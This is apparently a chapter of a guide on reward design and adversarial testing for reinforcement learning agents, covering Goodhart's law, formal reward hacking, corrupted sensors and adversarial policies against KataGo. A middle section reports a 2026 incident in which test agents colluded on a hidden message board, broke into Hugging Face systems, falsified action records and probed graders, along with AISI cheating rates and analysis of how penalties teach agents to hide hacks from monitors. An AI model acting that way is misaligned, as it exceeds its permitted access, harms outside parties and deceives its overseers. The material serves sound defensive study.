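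4. **Replay old opponents.** The tests should include every opponent that has beaten a released version or prompted an earlier revision, a sample of ordinary ones, and some that the team has never used in training. With 200 games per opponent for each version, a fall in the win rate from 95% to 85% is more than three standard errors. The team should set a minimum score for each important opponent, not only for the average.

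5. **Get independent approval.** Someone other than the author of the revised reward should decide whether to release the new agent, after seeing its results and a sample of its behaviour. An automatic search can propose a reward, but it shouldn't be able to approve one. If the review suggests that the objective itself is wrong, the people responsible for the system should decide that separately and rescore both versions. Operators should release the new agent to a small part of the system first and keep the old one ready to restore.

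## Find the ways the reward can be earned without the task

A reward has a gap wherever an agent can collect it without doing what the designer wanted. Agents in training and opponents will both find many of these gaps, so the designer benefits from looking for them first. The search has to cover both the reward formula and the grader, including the sensors and logs the grader relies on.

### Four ways a measure stops working

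The usual name for this problem is Goodhart's law, after a remark by the economist Charles Goodhart about monetary policy. Its popular version is "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". In 2018, Manheim and Garrabrant separated four mechanisms behind it:

| Form | Why the measure and the objective separate | Example from network defence | What helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regressional | The measure includes luck, and the top score usually includes a lot of it | The best of 100 defenders in one test does worse in the next | Retest the winners |
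| Extremal | The relationship holds in the usual range but not beyond it | Restoring machines more often keeps a network cleaner, until they restart so often that nobody can work | Look at what the highest scorers actually do |
| Causal | The measure and the objective share a cause, so raising one doesn't raise the other | Good security teams close alerts quickly, but closing alerts quickly doesn't make a network secure | Reward the outcome instead |
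| Adversarial | Someone who knows the measure acts to separate it from the objective | An intruder learns that defenders earn reward for quiet logs, and avoids leaving log entries | Measure things the opponent can't influence |

The regressional form is the mildest. If luck and skill vary equally and both follow bell curves, a defender that scores 10 points above average will score about 5 points above average when retested. Metoyer's best candidate rewards scored lower when retested, probably for this reason.

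Errors in a reward measure are worse when there is an adversary, because the adversary can make them more frequent. Suppose a log-based measure correctly scores 99% of intrusions. A designer who checks 1,000 past intrusions will find about ten errors and may reasonably accept that. But an intruder who knows which methods the measure misses will use one of them every time, so the measure will be wrong about every intrusion. High accuracy on past data is therefore weak evidence that a measure will stay accurate once opponents know about it.

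Opponents can also interfere with the designer's choice between agents. Suppose a company tests two defenders on live traffic and keeps the one with fewer recorded incidents. An intruder who can tell them apart can attack the better one noisily and leave the other alone, so the company keeps the worse one. An agent can also exploit its grader's errors, as the simulated robot hand did when it fooled the people watching it.

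### When a proxy is hackable

Skalse, Howe and colleagues, in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022), give a precise definition of a gap. Let J₁(π) be the expected return of policy π under the proxy, and J₂(π) its expected return under the true reward. The two rewards are hackable if there are policies π and π′ such that

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

In other words, switching from π to π′ raises the proxy and lowers the true reward.

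In the paper's example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. If the proxy rewards only the attic, cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, 1 to 0, while the owner prefers the two rooms, 2 to 1. This proxy is hackable because it reverses the owner's preference. If the proxy gives 1 each for the attic and the bedroom and 0 for the kitchen, it never reverses the owner's preference between two cleaning plans, so it isn't hackable.

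However, this holds only if the robot never randomises. Suppose one policy cleans the attic with probability 0.6 and does nothing else, which is worth 0.6 under both rewards. Another cleans the attic with probability 0.5 and always cleans the kitchen, which is worth 0.5 under the proxy and 1.5 to the owner. The proxy ranks the first policy higher, although the second is better for the owner. Skalse and colleagues prove that, over the set of all randomising policies, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is constant.

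The definition is so strict that a single pair of policies makes a proxy hackable, even if training would never move from one to the other and the loss would be tiny. Almost every practical reward is hackable in this sense, so a designer learns little from the label alone.

The definition is more useful as a recipe for testing. A designer with 20 saved policies can compute the reward and the evaluation score of each, then look among the 190 pairs for any that the two measures rank in opposite orders. In a simulator, the designer can also train an agent to earn a high reward and a low evaluation score. Any behaviour that achieves both is a gap between the reward and the evaluation. The definition assumes a fixed environment, which includes the opponents' policies, so the designer needs to repeat the test when the opponents change.

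### Why more training can make things worse

Training on a flawed proxy reward often improves performance on the real task at first and worsens it later. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains this geometrically. It describes each policy by how often the policy takes each action in each state, with later steps discounted. The policy's return is then the sum of these frequencies weighted by the rewards.

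An agent can't do everything all the time, so the possible frequencies of its actions form a shape with flat sides. Training moves the policy through this shape in the direction that raises the proxy. If the angle between the proxy and the true reward is less than 90 degrees, the first steps almost always raise both. Once the policy reaches a side of the shape, it can raise the proxy further only by moving along that side, which may lower the true reward.

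Suppose a defender divides its time between removing intruders, clearing alerts and doing nothing. Only removing intruders has real value. The proxy reward is 1 per unit of time spent removing intruders and 1.5 per unit of time spent clearing alerts.

| Removing intruders | Clearing alerts | Idle | Proxy | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| 20% | 30% | 50% | 0.65 | 0.2 |
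| 40% | 60% | 0% | 1.3 | 0.4 |
| 20% | 80% | 0% | 1.4 | 0.2 |
| 0% | 100% | 0% | 1.5 | 0 |

While the defender has idle time, it can both clear more alerts and remove more intruders. Once it has no idle time left, it can clear more alerts only by removing fewer intruders. The proxy counts only cleared alerts, so it keeps rising, and the training curve doesn't show the drop in removals.

To see how common this is, Karwowski and colleagues ran experiments in small grids, trees and randomly generated decision problems. They drew true rewards at random and built proxies at various distances from them. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments. That figure depends on how they drew the rewards, so it doesn't estimate how often rewards written by people fail. They also derived a rule for stopping training early that provably avoids the fall. In a contested environment, however,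 a less trained agent is usually easier to beat.

It also matters how large the proxy's errors can get. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) writes the measured score as M = G + ξ, where G is the goal and ξ is the error. It represents strong optimisation by considering only cases where M exceeds a threshold m, and raising m.

If G and ξ follow bell curves and G varies more, the expected goal keeps growing:

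E[G | M > m] ≈ m × (a + c)/(a + b + 2c),

where a is the variance of G, b is the variance of ξ, and c is their covariance. With a = 4, b = 1 and c = 0, about 80% of a very high score is real. The score becomes useless for ranking the very best cases, because its correlation with the goal falls towards zero, but pursuing it still improves the goal. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this the benign form. In the weak form, the goal stays below some level short of its maximum.

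In the strong form, the goal falls to its minimum. This happens in a model where huge errors are rare but not negligible and tend to occur when the goal is low. An extremely high score is then far more likely to come from a huge error than from good work. For one choice of error distribution, doubling a high threshold cuts the expected goal to about a quarter.

Majka and El-Mhamdi leave modeling an adversary to future work, but their result suggests that a designer should first look for places where the agent can make the error as large as it likes, whenever it likes, such as a file that holds its score and that it can edit. Fixing one such flaw probably does more good than making many ordinary measurements slightly more accurate.

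### Opponents who corrupt the measurement

Suppose a network defender earns 1 for each step without an alert, and an episode lasts 100 steps.

| What happens | Reward | Steps with a clean network |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody gets in | 100 | 100 |
| An intruder gets in after step 20 and stays hidden | 100 | 20 |
| Someone disables the alarm before the first step | 100 | Anything from 0 to 100 |
| An intruder gets in after step 20, and the defender finds and removes it at step 30, setting off one alert | 99 | 90 |

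The learning algorithm can't tell the first three episodes apart, and it treats the fourth as the worst even though the defender did its job well. If anything, training will teach the defender to stop looking for intruders. The intruder can cause this just by staying quiet, without access to the training system.

Opponents can also lower the reward. If an intruder triggers false alerts on 30 steps, a defender with a clean network earns only 70. A defender that has switched off its alarm still earns 100, so training against this intruder encourages switching it off.

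Skalse and colleagues cite a formal model of such cases, the corrupt reward Markov decision process, which Everitt and colleagues introduced in 2017. It separates the true reward from the possibly corrupted reward that the agent receives. Reward tampering occurs when the agent itself corrupts the process that produces its reward, for example by interfering with a sensor. Skalse and colleagues treat it as a special case of reward hacking. Some researchers distinguish the two, but the line between them isn't sharp, because a reward could in principle penalise tampering if the recorded state of the environment showed it.

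In a simulator, the designer can avoid most of this by calculating the reward from the true state of the network. In a real network, the designer can plant harmless test intrusions at random times and give no reward for an episode in which the alarm misses one, so that switching off the alarm earns nothing. Rewarding the defender for each planted intrusion it finds also gives it a reason to keep looking.

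An intruder who suppresses only its own alerts would still pass this test, so the grader needs a second source of information. If two sensors each miss 20% of intrusions independently, both miss only 4% of intrusions. But if both send their readings to the same log server, an intruder who controls that server defeats both, so it makes sense to keep the sensors and their logs on separate machines with separate passwords.

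### The July 2026 incident at OpenAI

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, without being told to. They had been assigned a benchmark called ExploitGym, in which each task gives an agent software with a known vulnerability. The agent has to exploit it to retrieve a secret string, called a flag, and succeeds by submitting the correct flag.

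According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, no model had ever solved 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks (22%). OpenAI meant the agents to work separately, but many found a way to leave messages for one another. Of the tasks they discussed on this message board, 93% were unsolved, which made an unsolved task about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one.

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives an outside account. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI examining about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning, and found that roughly 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 of those joined the attack on Hugging Face.

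A task that no model has solved isn't necessarily impossible. According to Wijk and colleagues, the benchmark's creators estimate that 30–40% of the target programs can't be exploited through the intended vulnerability. That would be at least 269 tasks, well above the 198 that no model has solved. The estimate may be too high, or models may have obtained some correct flags by other routes. The second explanation is plausible because OpenAI's version of the test checked only the flag, not how the agent got it.

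Impossible tasks and persistence probably both contributed to the cheating, so the 93% figure also doesn't show that impossibility alone caused it. Agents stuck on a task keep working for longer, and OpenAI found that agents with larger reasoning budgets were more likely to use the message board.

### Cheating that training had rewarded

OpenAI traced some of this behaviour to how it had trained the models. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a software library by sending inputs to a hidden copy and comparing the outputs. Instead, the agent got access to the hidden copy and submitted it as its answer. The grader rewarded this, and training reinforced it.

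Another agent had to publish a post displaying a particular update time on a mock social media site. The site had no way to set the time, so the task was impossible as written. The agent took control of the machine it was running on and changed the time directly, and the grader gave this a positive reward too.

OpenAI then reviewed the models' written reasoning from past training. Cheating had increased over the runs that contributed to the incident, mostly through looking up answers on public websites or in a project's version history. In one run, agents also increasingly probed systems outside their task. In another analysis, unauthorised messages between agents stayed about equally common, but serious ones, such as those sharing data, rose sharply. OpenAI believes these messages grew out of training in which agents learned to collaborate through an official tool.

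These trends fit the idea that rewarding one kind of cheating encourages others. But OpenAI was reviewing old records and had no comparison model trained without the faulty tasks, so other changes during training could explain part of the increase.

Anthropic had tested the idea more directly in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, published in November 2025. Its researchers gave a model information about ways to cheat on coding tasks, then trained it on tasks where those methods worked. As the model learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in unrelated tests, and sometimes sabotaged code meant to detect cheating. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting greatly reduced the other misbehavior, although it still cheated. Because the researchers had taught the model about the cheats beforehand, the experiment shows that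 learning to cheat can lead to wider misbehavior, but not how often this happens in ordinary training.

### What the agents were looking for

OpenAI says the agents were trying to find or steal the solutions to their tasks. But Wijk and colleagues conclude that the attack on Hugging Face was more an attempt to find out how the scorer worked.

Within hours of setting up the message board, agents had worked out how to calculate the correct flag for any task, and submitting it would have earned a passing score. But the agents had read the paper that describes the benchmark, and they expected another model to read their transcripts and disqualify any flag obtained in the wrong way, a check OpenAI hadn't included.

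So the agents spent several days trying to defeat a check that didn't exist. They tried to replace the target software with an easier version, falsify the records of their actions, and interfere with the grading. They searched Hugging Face partly to look for records of other attempts that would show how the scorer worked.

The two explanations are partly compatible, since hundreds of agents needn't all have had the same aim. But they suggest different priorities for a designer. Locking away the answers makes sense if agents want to steal them, but it wouldn't have stopped agents that already had the correct flag and were looking for a way to make it seem legitimate.

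The accounts also differ on tampering. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. Wijk and colleagues found falsified outputs in at least 96 of their transcripts, or about 7%, all in what looked like small tests. The two accounts may refer to different records, but neither resolves the difference. Wijk and colleagues hadn't seen OpenAI's report before publication.

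Neither investigation could establish what the agents would have done with solvable tasks, or whether their cheating would eventually have succeeded. Many of the agents stopped abruptly on July 12, before they could submit an answer. Wijk and colleagues had no access to the internal research model behind about 95% of the agents, and they had agreed with OpenAI that the investigation would not cover the origins of the behaviour in training. Wijk and colleagues also relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model involved in the attack, to read the transcripts, and they say they can't rule out that it misled them.

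### How often models cheat in tests

The incident involved an unusually persistent model and an enormous number of agents, so it is weak evidence of how common cheating is. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, looked for unprompted cheating in its own cybersecurity tests, which also ask models to find a hidden flag. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (2026) defines cheating as using a shortcut that breaks the rules or falls outside the task's scope.

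AISI used a language model to read each run and mark any attempt to cheat. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rates, and The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports 475 runs per model.

| Model | Runs with an attempt to cheat |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
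| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

If the runs were independent, the standard error would be between 1.2 and 1.6 percentage points. The differences among the three OpenAI models could easily be due to chance, but the gap between the top and bottom rows probably isn't. AISI found no clear relationship between capability and cheating, and attributes much of the variation to how developers train their models.

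These figures include unsuccessful attempts. AISI treats them as lower bounds because its monitor may have missed some attempts. AISI staff also review transcripts by hand before publishing capability results, and to the best of AISI's knowledge, no undetected cheating has inflated those results.

Asking a model whether it cheated didn't work well. Models described their cheating as wrong less than half the time, and often presented it as allowed. Their written reasoning was also incomplete. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 4.7 wrote no reasoning for 87% of its cheating actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning gave no sign of the violation in 40% of cases.

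In AISI's most serious case, the task was again impossible, because staff had misconfigured the test. The model ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's evaluation systems. The attempt set off a security alert but caused no damage.

### What an impossible task pays

Suppose an agent faces a task it can't solve. Admitting failure earns 0. A hack earns 1 if nobody notices and loses 1 if the grader catches it, which happens 30% of the time. The hack is therefore worth

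0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 1 = 0.4.

An agent that learns this reward well will cheat. The designer can create the same incentive in a contested environment, without any faulty tasks, by training an agent against an opponent it can't beat.

One solution is to give a reward of 0.5 for reporting that the task is impossible, which is more than 0.4. But if nobody checks the reports, the agent can earn 0.5 by giving up on a solvable task. If its chance of solving that task is 0.4, and it only has time to try or to report, not both, giving up earns more on average.

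If the agent can try first and report afterwards, trying earns 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7 on average, which is more than the 0.5 it gets for giving up immediately. However, some of the reports will be false, and an agent with a limited budget may still prefer to give up immediately.

The designer can also check some of the reports. Suppose the agent loses 1 when the designer checks a false report. If the designer checks a third of reports, a false one earns 0.5 × 2/3 − 1/3 = 0 on average, while a true one still earns 0.5. The table shows which choice earns the most, and how much it earns, when the agent has time for only one.

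| Chance of solving the task honestly | No report checks, 30% of hacks caught | A third of reports checked, 30% of hacks caught | A third of reports checked, 50% of hacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Report (0.5) | Report (0.5) | Report (0.5) |
| 0.1 | False report (0.5) | Hack (0.4) | Try (0.1) |
| 0.4 | False report (0.5) | Hack or try (0.4) | Try (0.4) |
| 0.8 | Try (0.8) | Try (0.8) | Try (0.8) |

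Checking reports stops the agent from giving up too early, but on hard tasks it may then switch to hacking, so the designer also has to catch more of the hacks. Removing every impossible task wouldn't eliminate hacking, because a hack worth 0.4 beats an honest attempt at any task the agent has less than a 40% chance of solving.

### Choosing between remedies

Repairing faulty tasks is the best place to start, since it removes the strongest reason to cheat and makes the results more meaningful. Before adding a task to training, the designer can require a working solution that follows the rules. This requirement is harder to meet for tasks at the limit of what anyone can do. Deleting all 198 unsolved ExploitGym tasks, for instance, might remove the ones that would show real progress. OpenAI says it tries to fix faulty training tasks but, given the scale of its training runs, can't guarantee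 that every problem is solvable.

Because some faulty tasks will remain, it is worth rewarding the agent for honest reports about whether a task can be solved. The designer can check these reports with little effort by mixing in tasks already known to be solvable or impossible. These known tasks have to look like the others, or the agent may learn to be honest only on them. The reports also help the designer find tasks that need repair.

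The grader should also be separate from the agent, so that the agent can't change the grader, the reference answer or the official record of its actions. Ideally the grader runs on another machine and receives only the finished work. Even running the grader in the agent's workspace can reveal information, since some of the ExploitGym agents set up scripts to report back when the scorer read their files. But separation doesn't help if the grader rewards the wrong thing. If it checks only the flag, it will accept a flag that the agent obtained by cheating, however well the grader is protected.

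Clear instructions may also help. In preliminary tests after the incident, OpenAI found that agents could be more than 100 times less likely to break into systems outside their task when they ran with the instructions and software used in its products. But instructions alone hadn't been enough in July, when the agents were told to use only the specified vulnerability and that any other approach would fail.

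Penalties are the riskiest remedy. If the grader catches a hack with probability c and deducts k, the hack is worth

(1 − c) − kc = 1 − c(1 + k).

When the grader catches 30% of hacks (c = 0.3), raising the penalty from 1 to 3 lowers the expected reward of a hack from 0.4 to −0.2, which should stop the agent from hacking. But if the agent learns to hide its hacks so that the grader catches only 10% of them, each is still worth 0.6 on average. Hiding them gains the agent 0.8 per hack, compared with 0.4 under the lower penalty. A larger penalty therefore gives the agent more reason both to avoid hacking and to hide it, and which it learns depends on which is easier.

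The Hugging Face incident offers some indirect support for this concern. The agents worked hard to falsify their actions because they expected to fail if a scorer read them, but they made little effort to hide their reasoning. Wijk and colleagues suggest this may be because OpenAI tries not to train on its models' reasoning, though they aren't sure. The incident wasn't a controlled test of penalties, so it can't show that training with penalties would have the same effect.

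OpenAI now plans to use reward models that discourage misaligned behaviour during training, and to monitor reasoning across training and evaluation. It says that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But if a monitor's verdicts also determine the reward, the agent has an incentive to learn what the monitor misses. Keeping at least one monitor out of the reward, and using its findings to repair tasks and stop bad training runs, is safer. If the monitor that affects the reward detects less and less cheating but the separate one still detects as much as before, the agent is probably learning to hide it.

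## Test the trained agent with opponents built to beat it

By its final test, a trained agent has usually earned a high reward and won many times, mostly against opponents that weren't searching for its weaknesses. Those wins are weak evidence of how it will do against an opponent that is searching for them, so the designer has to build one to get better evidence.

### What 1,000 games can show

Suppose an agent plays 1,000 games against one opponent and loses none. If its true loss rate is p, the chance of no losses is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰, which is about 5% when p is 0.003. The designer can therefore be 95% confident that the loss rate against that opponent is below about 0.3%.

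That figure applies only to the opponent in the test. A new opponent could learn one line of play that beats the agent and win every game by repeating it, and this would be consistent with all 1,000 results. Playing 100,000 games against the old opponent would lower the limit to 0.003%, but would give no information about the new one.

A stronger test opponent doesn't reliably solve this. The near-equilibrium player missed most of the possible winnings against the Leduc poker agent of Timbers and colleagues, but a player computed the same way won 87% of the possible winnings in Liar's Dice, a bluffing game. A designer who sees only the match results can't tell how much more an opponent could have won.

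### How to train an adversary

The basic method, which Timbers and colleagues used for large games, is to freeze the agent and train a new policy to beat it. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) call the frozen agent the victim and the new policy the adversary in *Adversarial Policies*. Their adversary's reward depends only on the result, and is positive for a win and negative for a loss or draw.

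The result is a lower bound on exploitability. In a symmetric game where a win scores 1 and a loss scores −1, an adversary that wins 80% of games and loses the rest averages 0.6 points a game, so the victim's exploitability is at least 0.6.

An adversary that fails to win is much harder to interpret. When Timbers and colleagues attacked a chess program, their exploiter learned to beat the version saved after 50,000 training updates, but none saved after 100,000 or more. They suspect that the exploiter never won a game against the later versions and so had no reward to learn from, though those versions may have had fewer weaknesses.

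Different exploiters also miss different weaknesses. In a simplified version of Texas hold'em, the learned exploiter found 99% of the available winnings against a player who acts at random, but only 69% against one who always calls. An older method with built-in poker knowledge found 65% against the random player and 99% against the one who always calls. *Mean-Field Diffuser* (2026) trains three exploiters with different methods and reports the best result. This is sensible, although all three could still miss the same weakness.

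The test also depends on how much access the adversary has to the victim. In Gleave and colleagues' experiments, the adversaries could only watch the victim act. Those in the Go experiments had gray-box access, meaning they could also run the victim's neural network on any position but couldn't read its weights. Both kinds could train against the victim without limit. Designers already have all this access to their own agents and should use it to find weaknesses before someone else does.

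### Simulated robots

Gleave and colleagues attacked the simulated humanoids that Bansal and colleagues had trained by self-play. The victims had trained for 680 million to 1.36 billion steps. Each adversary trained for 20 million steps, less than 3% as many, which took about eight hours on four processor cores.

In one game, a runner tries to cross a line and a blocker tries to stop it. The blocker from the original training won 47% of matches, while the adversary won 86% without ever standing up. It dropped to the floor in a contorted position, and the runner fell over without being touched.

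To find out why the adversary was winning, the researchers replaced the runner's view of its opponent with a fixed, normal starting position. The runner then beat the adversary in 99% of games, but it lost more often to the ordinary blocker, whose win rate rose to 78%. The adversary had therefore been winning by influencing what the runner saw. Unfamiliar behaviour alone wasn't enough to beat the runner, since opponents that moved at random or lay limp won less than 1% of games.

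The attack worked less well elsewhere. In humanoid wrestling, where falling over loses the game, the adversary knelt in the middle of the ring. One victim fell in 88% of games while trying to tackle it. The adversaries trained against two other victims won only 62% and 45% of their games, less than ordinary opponents did. Adversaries did poorly with four-legged bodies, whose positions are described by fewer numbers, which gives an opponent less to manipulate.

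Retraining the runner against its adversary cut that adversary's win rate to about 10%. But a new adversary then beat the retrained runner at least as often as the old one had beaten the original runner, this time by lying down and tripping it.

### KataGo

The humanoids were clumsy, so more skilled agents might not have shared their weaknesses. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) tested this on KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations, and "visits" measure how much it searches before each move. With 4,096 visits, it is already much stronger than the best human players.

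Wang and colleagues first trained a new adversary against early versions of KataGo that didn't search, so that it could win some games, then moved on to stronger versions and deeper search as it improved.

Wang and colleagues' first adversary took 20.4 days of computing on one V100 graphics processor, about 0.13% of the computing used to train KataGo. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the computer scoring rules. Timbers and colleagues had found a similar weakness in their own Go program, and note that human players would have scored those games as wins for the program. When Wang and colleagues forbade KataGo to pass while passing could still change the result, the adversary lost all 1,000 test games.

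They repeated the attack on the patched program and found a more serious weakness. The new adversary gets KataGo to build a large ring of connected stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at more than 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. The table shows the adversary's results against KataGo without the patch.

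| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

Giving KataGo more search lowered the adversary's win rate, but searching 10 million visits takes over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. The win rate at that setting has a standard error of about six percentage points, so the exact decline is uncertain. Training the adversary took 2,223 GPU days, which Wang and colleagues estimated at 14% of the compute used to train KataGo. A later estimate of KataGo's training compute lowers that share to 10%.

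### Three attempts at defence

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three ways to remove the weakness. KataGo's developers had begun the first in December 2022, by starting a small share of self-play games from positions with rings. For the second, the researchers spent nine rounds alternating between training an adversary and retraining KataGo. For the third, they trained a new Go program with a vision transformer, a type of neural network that processes the board differently from KataGo's convolutional network.

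They then trained new adversaries against each defended program. The compute column includes any training that an adversary inherited from an earlier one.

| Defence | Defender's visits per move | Adversary's compute, as a share of the defender's | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring positions, December 2023 version | 512 | 6% | 91% |
| Ring positions, May 2024 version | 65,536 | 9% | 56% |
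| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 | 5% | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 26% | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 467% | 78% |

The share in the bottom row is large mainly because the transformer program was trained for only 563 GPU days. Adapting the existing ring adversary to beat it took about 409 GPU days.

The defences worked against attacks the programs had already faced. After nine rounds, the defended KataGo needed only a modest amount of search to beat all the earlier adversaries. But new adversaries found attacks that used rings of slightly different shapes or with different stones inside. People can easily defend against all these variants, while the program seems to have learned each one separately. Finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing as learning to resist them.

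The adversary in the top row found a different weakness. It gets KataGo to give away two stones for no benefit, and a rule against repeating earlier board positions then stops KataGo from recapturing. This attack works less well when KataGo searches more deeply.

Of the fixes described here, only Wang and colleagues' ban on early passing completely stopped the attack it targeted. They could state exactly which move to forbid, but nobody has written an equally simple rule for rings.

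### Evidence from other games

The Go results describe programs from 2024 and earlier, and results from later work on other games are mixed. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) trained exploiters against saved versions of an agent for Liar's Poker, another bluffing game. The exploiters averaged a reward of about 1.0 per round against a version trained for only 10,000 steps, and less against later versions. Self-play therefore seems to have made this agent harder to exploit, although the exploiters used a small network and may have missed weaknesses in the later versions.

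*Reinforcement Learning: From Algorithms To Foundation Models* (2026) reports less encouraging results for the fighting game Street Fighter. Agents from two-player training were generally harder to exploit than one trained alone, but producing agents that an exploiter couldn't beat was still difficult with existing methods.

*When Actions Disappear* (2026) studied an adversary that removes some of the victim's available actions. In the smallest version of Leduc poker, an adversary that chose which actions to remove did 2.2 times as much damage as one that removed them at random. In the largest version, it did 4.8 times as much. Longer training under attack didn't help the victims recover. An ordinary opponent can't remove actions, but a network intruder could do something similar by disabling the defender's tools.

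### Why the correct reward left the weakness

KataGo's reward for winning was correct. Losing a ring of stones usually means losing the game, which the reward penalises in full. The weakness survived training because the mistake almost never affected the result of a self-play game.

David Wu, KataGo's creator, gave a probable explanation in a Go forum thread called *Ars Technica article about go*. The network seems to have learned to judge whether a group of stones is safe by something like walking along it in every direction and counting its open spaces. When the group forms a ring, the walk never ends, so the network counts the same spaces repeatedly and rates the group as very safe. Wu estimates that the method works on more than 99.9% of data from natural games, and even where it fails, the group often survives by luck.

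Suppose a ring decides one self-play game in 10,000. A version of KataGo without the error would win at most one extra game in 10,000, raising its win rate against the old version from 50% to 50.01%. Measuring the win rate with a standard error as small as that difference would take about 25 million games. But the old version loses almost every game against an opponent who always creates a ring.

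A better reward wouldn't have changed this, because an extra penalty for losing a ring would apply as rarely as the losses themselves occurred. Putting rings into about 0.08% of self-play games did help. It left the reward alone and changed the situations in which the program earned it. Although the reward determines which results count, a mistake affects the result only if the opponents and starting positions expose it.

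More examples didn't fully solve the problem either, since the defended programs still failed on new kinds of ring. The transformer experiment makes it unlikely that convolutional networks are the cause. Tseng and colleagues consider self-play itself a likely remaining cause, because an agent that plays only against an equal that reasons the same way has little reason to explore. They suggest trying methods that train a population of strategies or aim more directly at an equilibrium, but didn't test these on Go.

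### How much these attacks matter

Finding the ring attack took far more access than a real opponent would have, but using it takes much less. The search required a huge number of practice games and repeated queries to KataGo's network. One of Wang's co-authors, a Go expert, studied the adversary's games and then beat a top-ranked KataGo bot more than 90% of the time on a public server, without computer help. He even won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, which would normally make a professional almost unbeatable.

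The adversary itself transferred less well, winning only 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other strong Go programs. Keeping a system private therefore makes an attack harder, but an attacker may still learn enough to beat it by studying a similar public system.

The adversaries also lose to most amateurs, but an attacker only needs to beat the system they are attacking. The losses to amateurs show that the adversaries are exploiting a particular weakness instead of playing better Go. A designer who ranked opponents by general strength would put these adversaries near the bottom and probably never test against them.

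Average strength matters more than robustness in some uses. Someone who reviews their own games with KataGo loses little if it occasionally misjudges a ring. Making KataGo more robust also weakened its ordinary play. After nine rounds of defence, it lost 66% of its games to the version it had started from, with both using 4,096 visits. That loss of strength would not be worth accepting in a training partner, but it may be in a system whose opponents gain from each win and can repeat it.

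Tseng and colleagues therefore also measure how much compute it takes to train a winning adversary. An experiment gives only an upper limit, since somebody may find an attack that needs less. For a 50% win rate, the limit is never more than the compute used to train the agent itself, because an equally strong copy would win half the games. Comparing the adversary's training compute with the agent's helps in judging whether an attack is worth an opponent's effort, which can't be judged from the win rate alone.

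### A test plan

Each test in this plan can reveal a fault in a different part of the design:

| Test | Result that calls for a change | Where to go back to |
|---|---|---|
| Score the agent with a measure kept out of training | People object to the behaviour that scores highest | The definition of success |
| Plot reward against that score over training | Reward rises while the score stalls or falls | The search for ways to earn reward without the task |
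| The same plot | Both stay flat from the start | The choice between sparse and intermediate rewards |
| Remove one reward term at a time | The score is as good or better without the term | The choice of reward terms |
| Remove a penalty | A forbidden act becomes common | The limits, if no victory could justify the act |
| Use opponents and timings held out of training | The score drops sharply | The choice of training opponents |
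| Train a fresh adversary after every fix | It wins by fair play | The choice of training opponents |
| The same test | It wins through a fault in the simulator or grader | The search for ways to earn reward without the task |
| Repeat the whole training run | Only some runs produce a good agent | The reward, if the poor runs never learned the task, and otherwise the training opponents |

In a simulator, the designer can calculate the evaluation score from the true state, as Bates and colleagues did for network defence. If the designer also uses that score to choose among saved agents, it is no longer an independent test of the chosen agent, so the designer should reserve some opponents and test games for the final result.

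In zero-sum self-play, the two sides' rewards always cancel, so their average stays at zero however much the agents improve. To show progress, the designer should play saved versions of the agent against a fixed set of opponents and plot both the training reward and the evaluation score. The designer should also plot, as a separate curve, the result against the opponent that the agent does worst against.

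Testing the agent without a reward term requires new training runs. Removing each of six terms in turn, with five runs per version, takes 35 runs, including five with the full reward. If two bonuses encourage the same behaviour, removing only one may have no effect, even though removing both would. The designer should therefore retrain after deleting a term, before deciding whether to delete another.

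The test should include opponents and attack timings that the agent did not face in training. If attackers in training always strike between steps 20 and 40, the test should include attacks at steps 2 and 95, two attacks in a row, and episodes twice as long. Some opponents should come from a separate training run. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* describes an additional method, MADRID, that takes less compute. It searches for situations in which the agent fails and does not require training an adversary.

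It is worth training new adversaries both from the last successful one and from an earlier version. In the Go experiments, adversaries that continued from a ring attack found more ring attacks, while the one that discovered the two-stone trick had started from a version that didn't yet use rings. The designer should attack the exact version of the agent due for release, because Wang and colleagues found that attacks on one version of KataGo often failed on another. For the same reason, language models need attackers trained against the current model.

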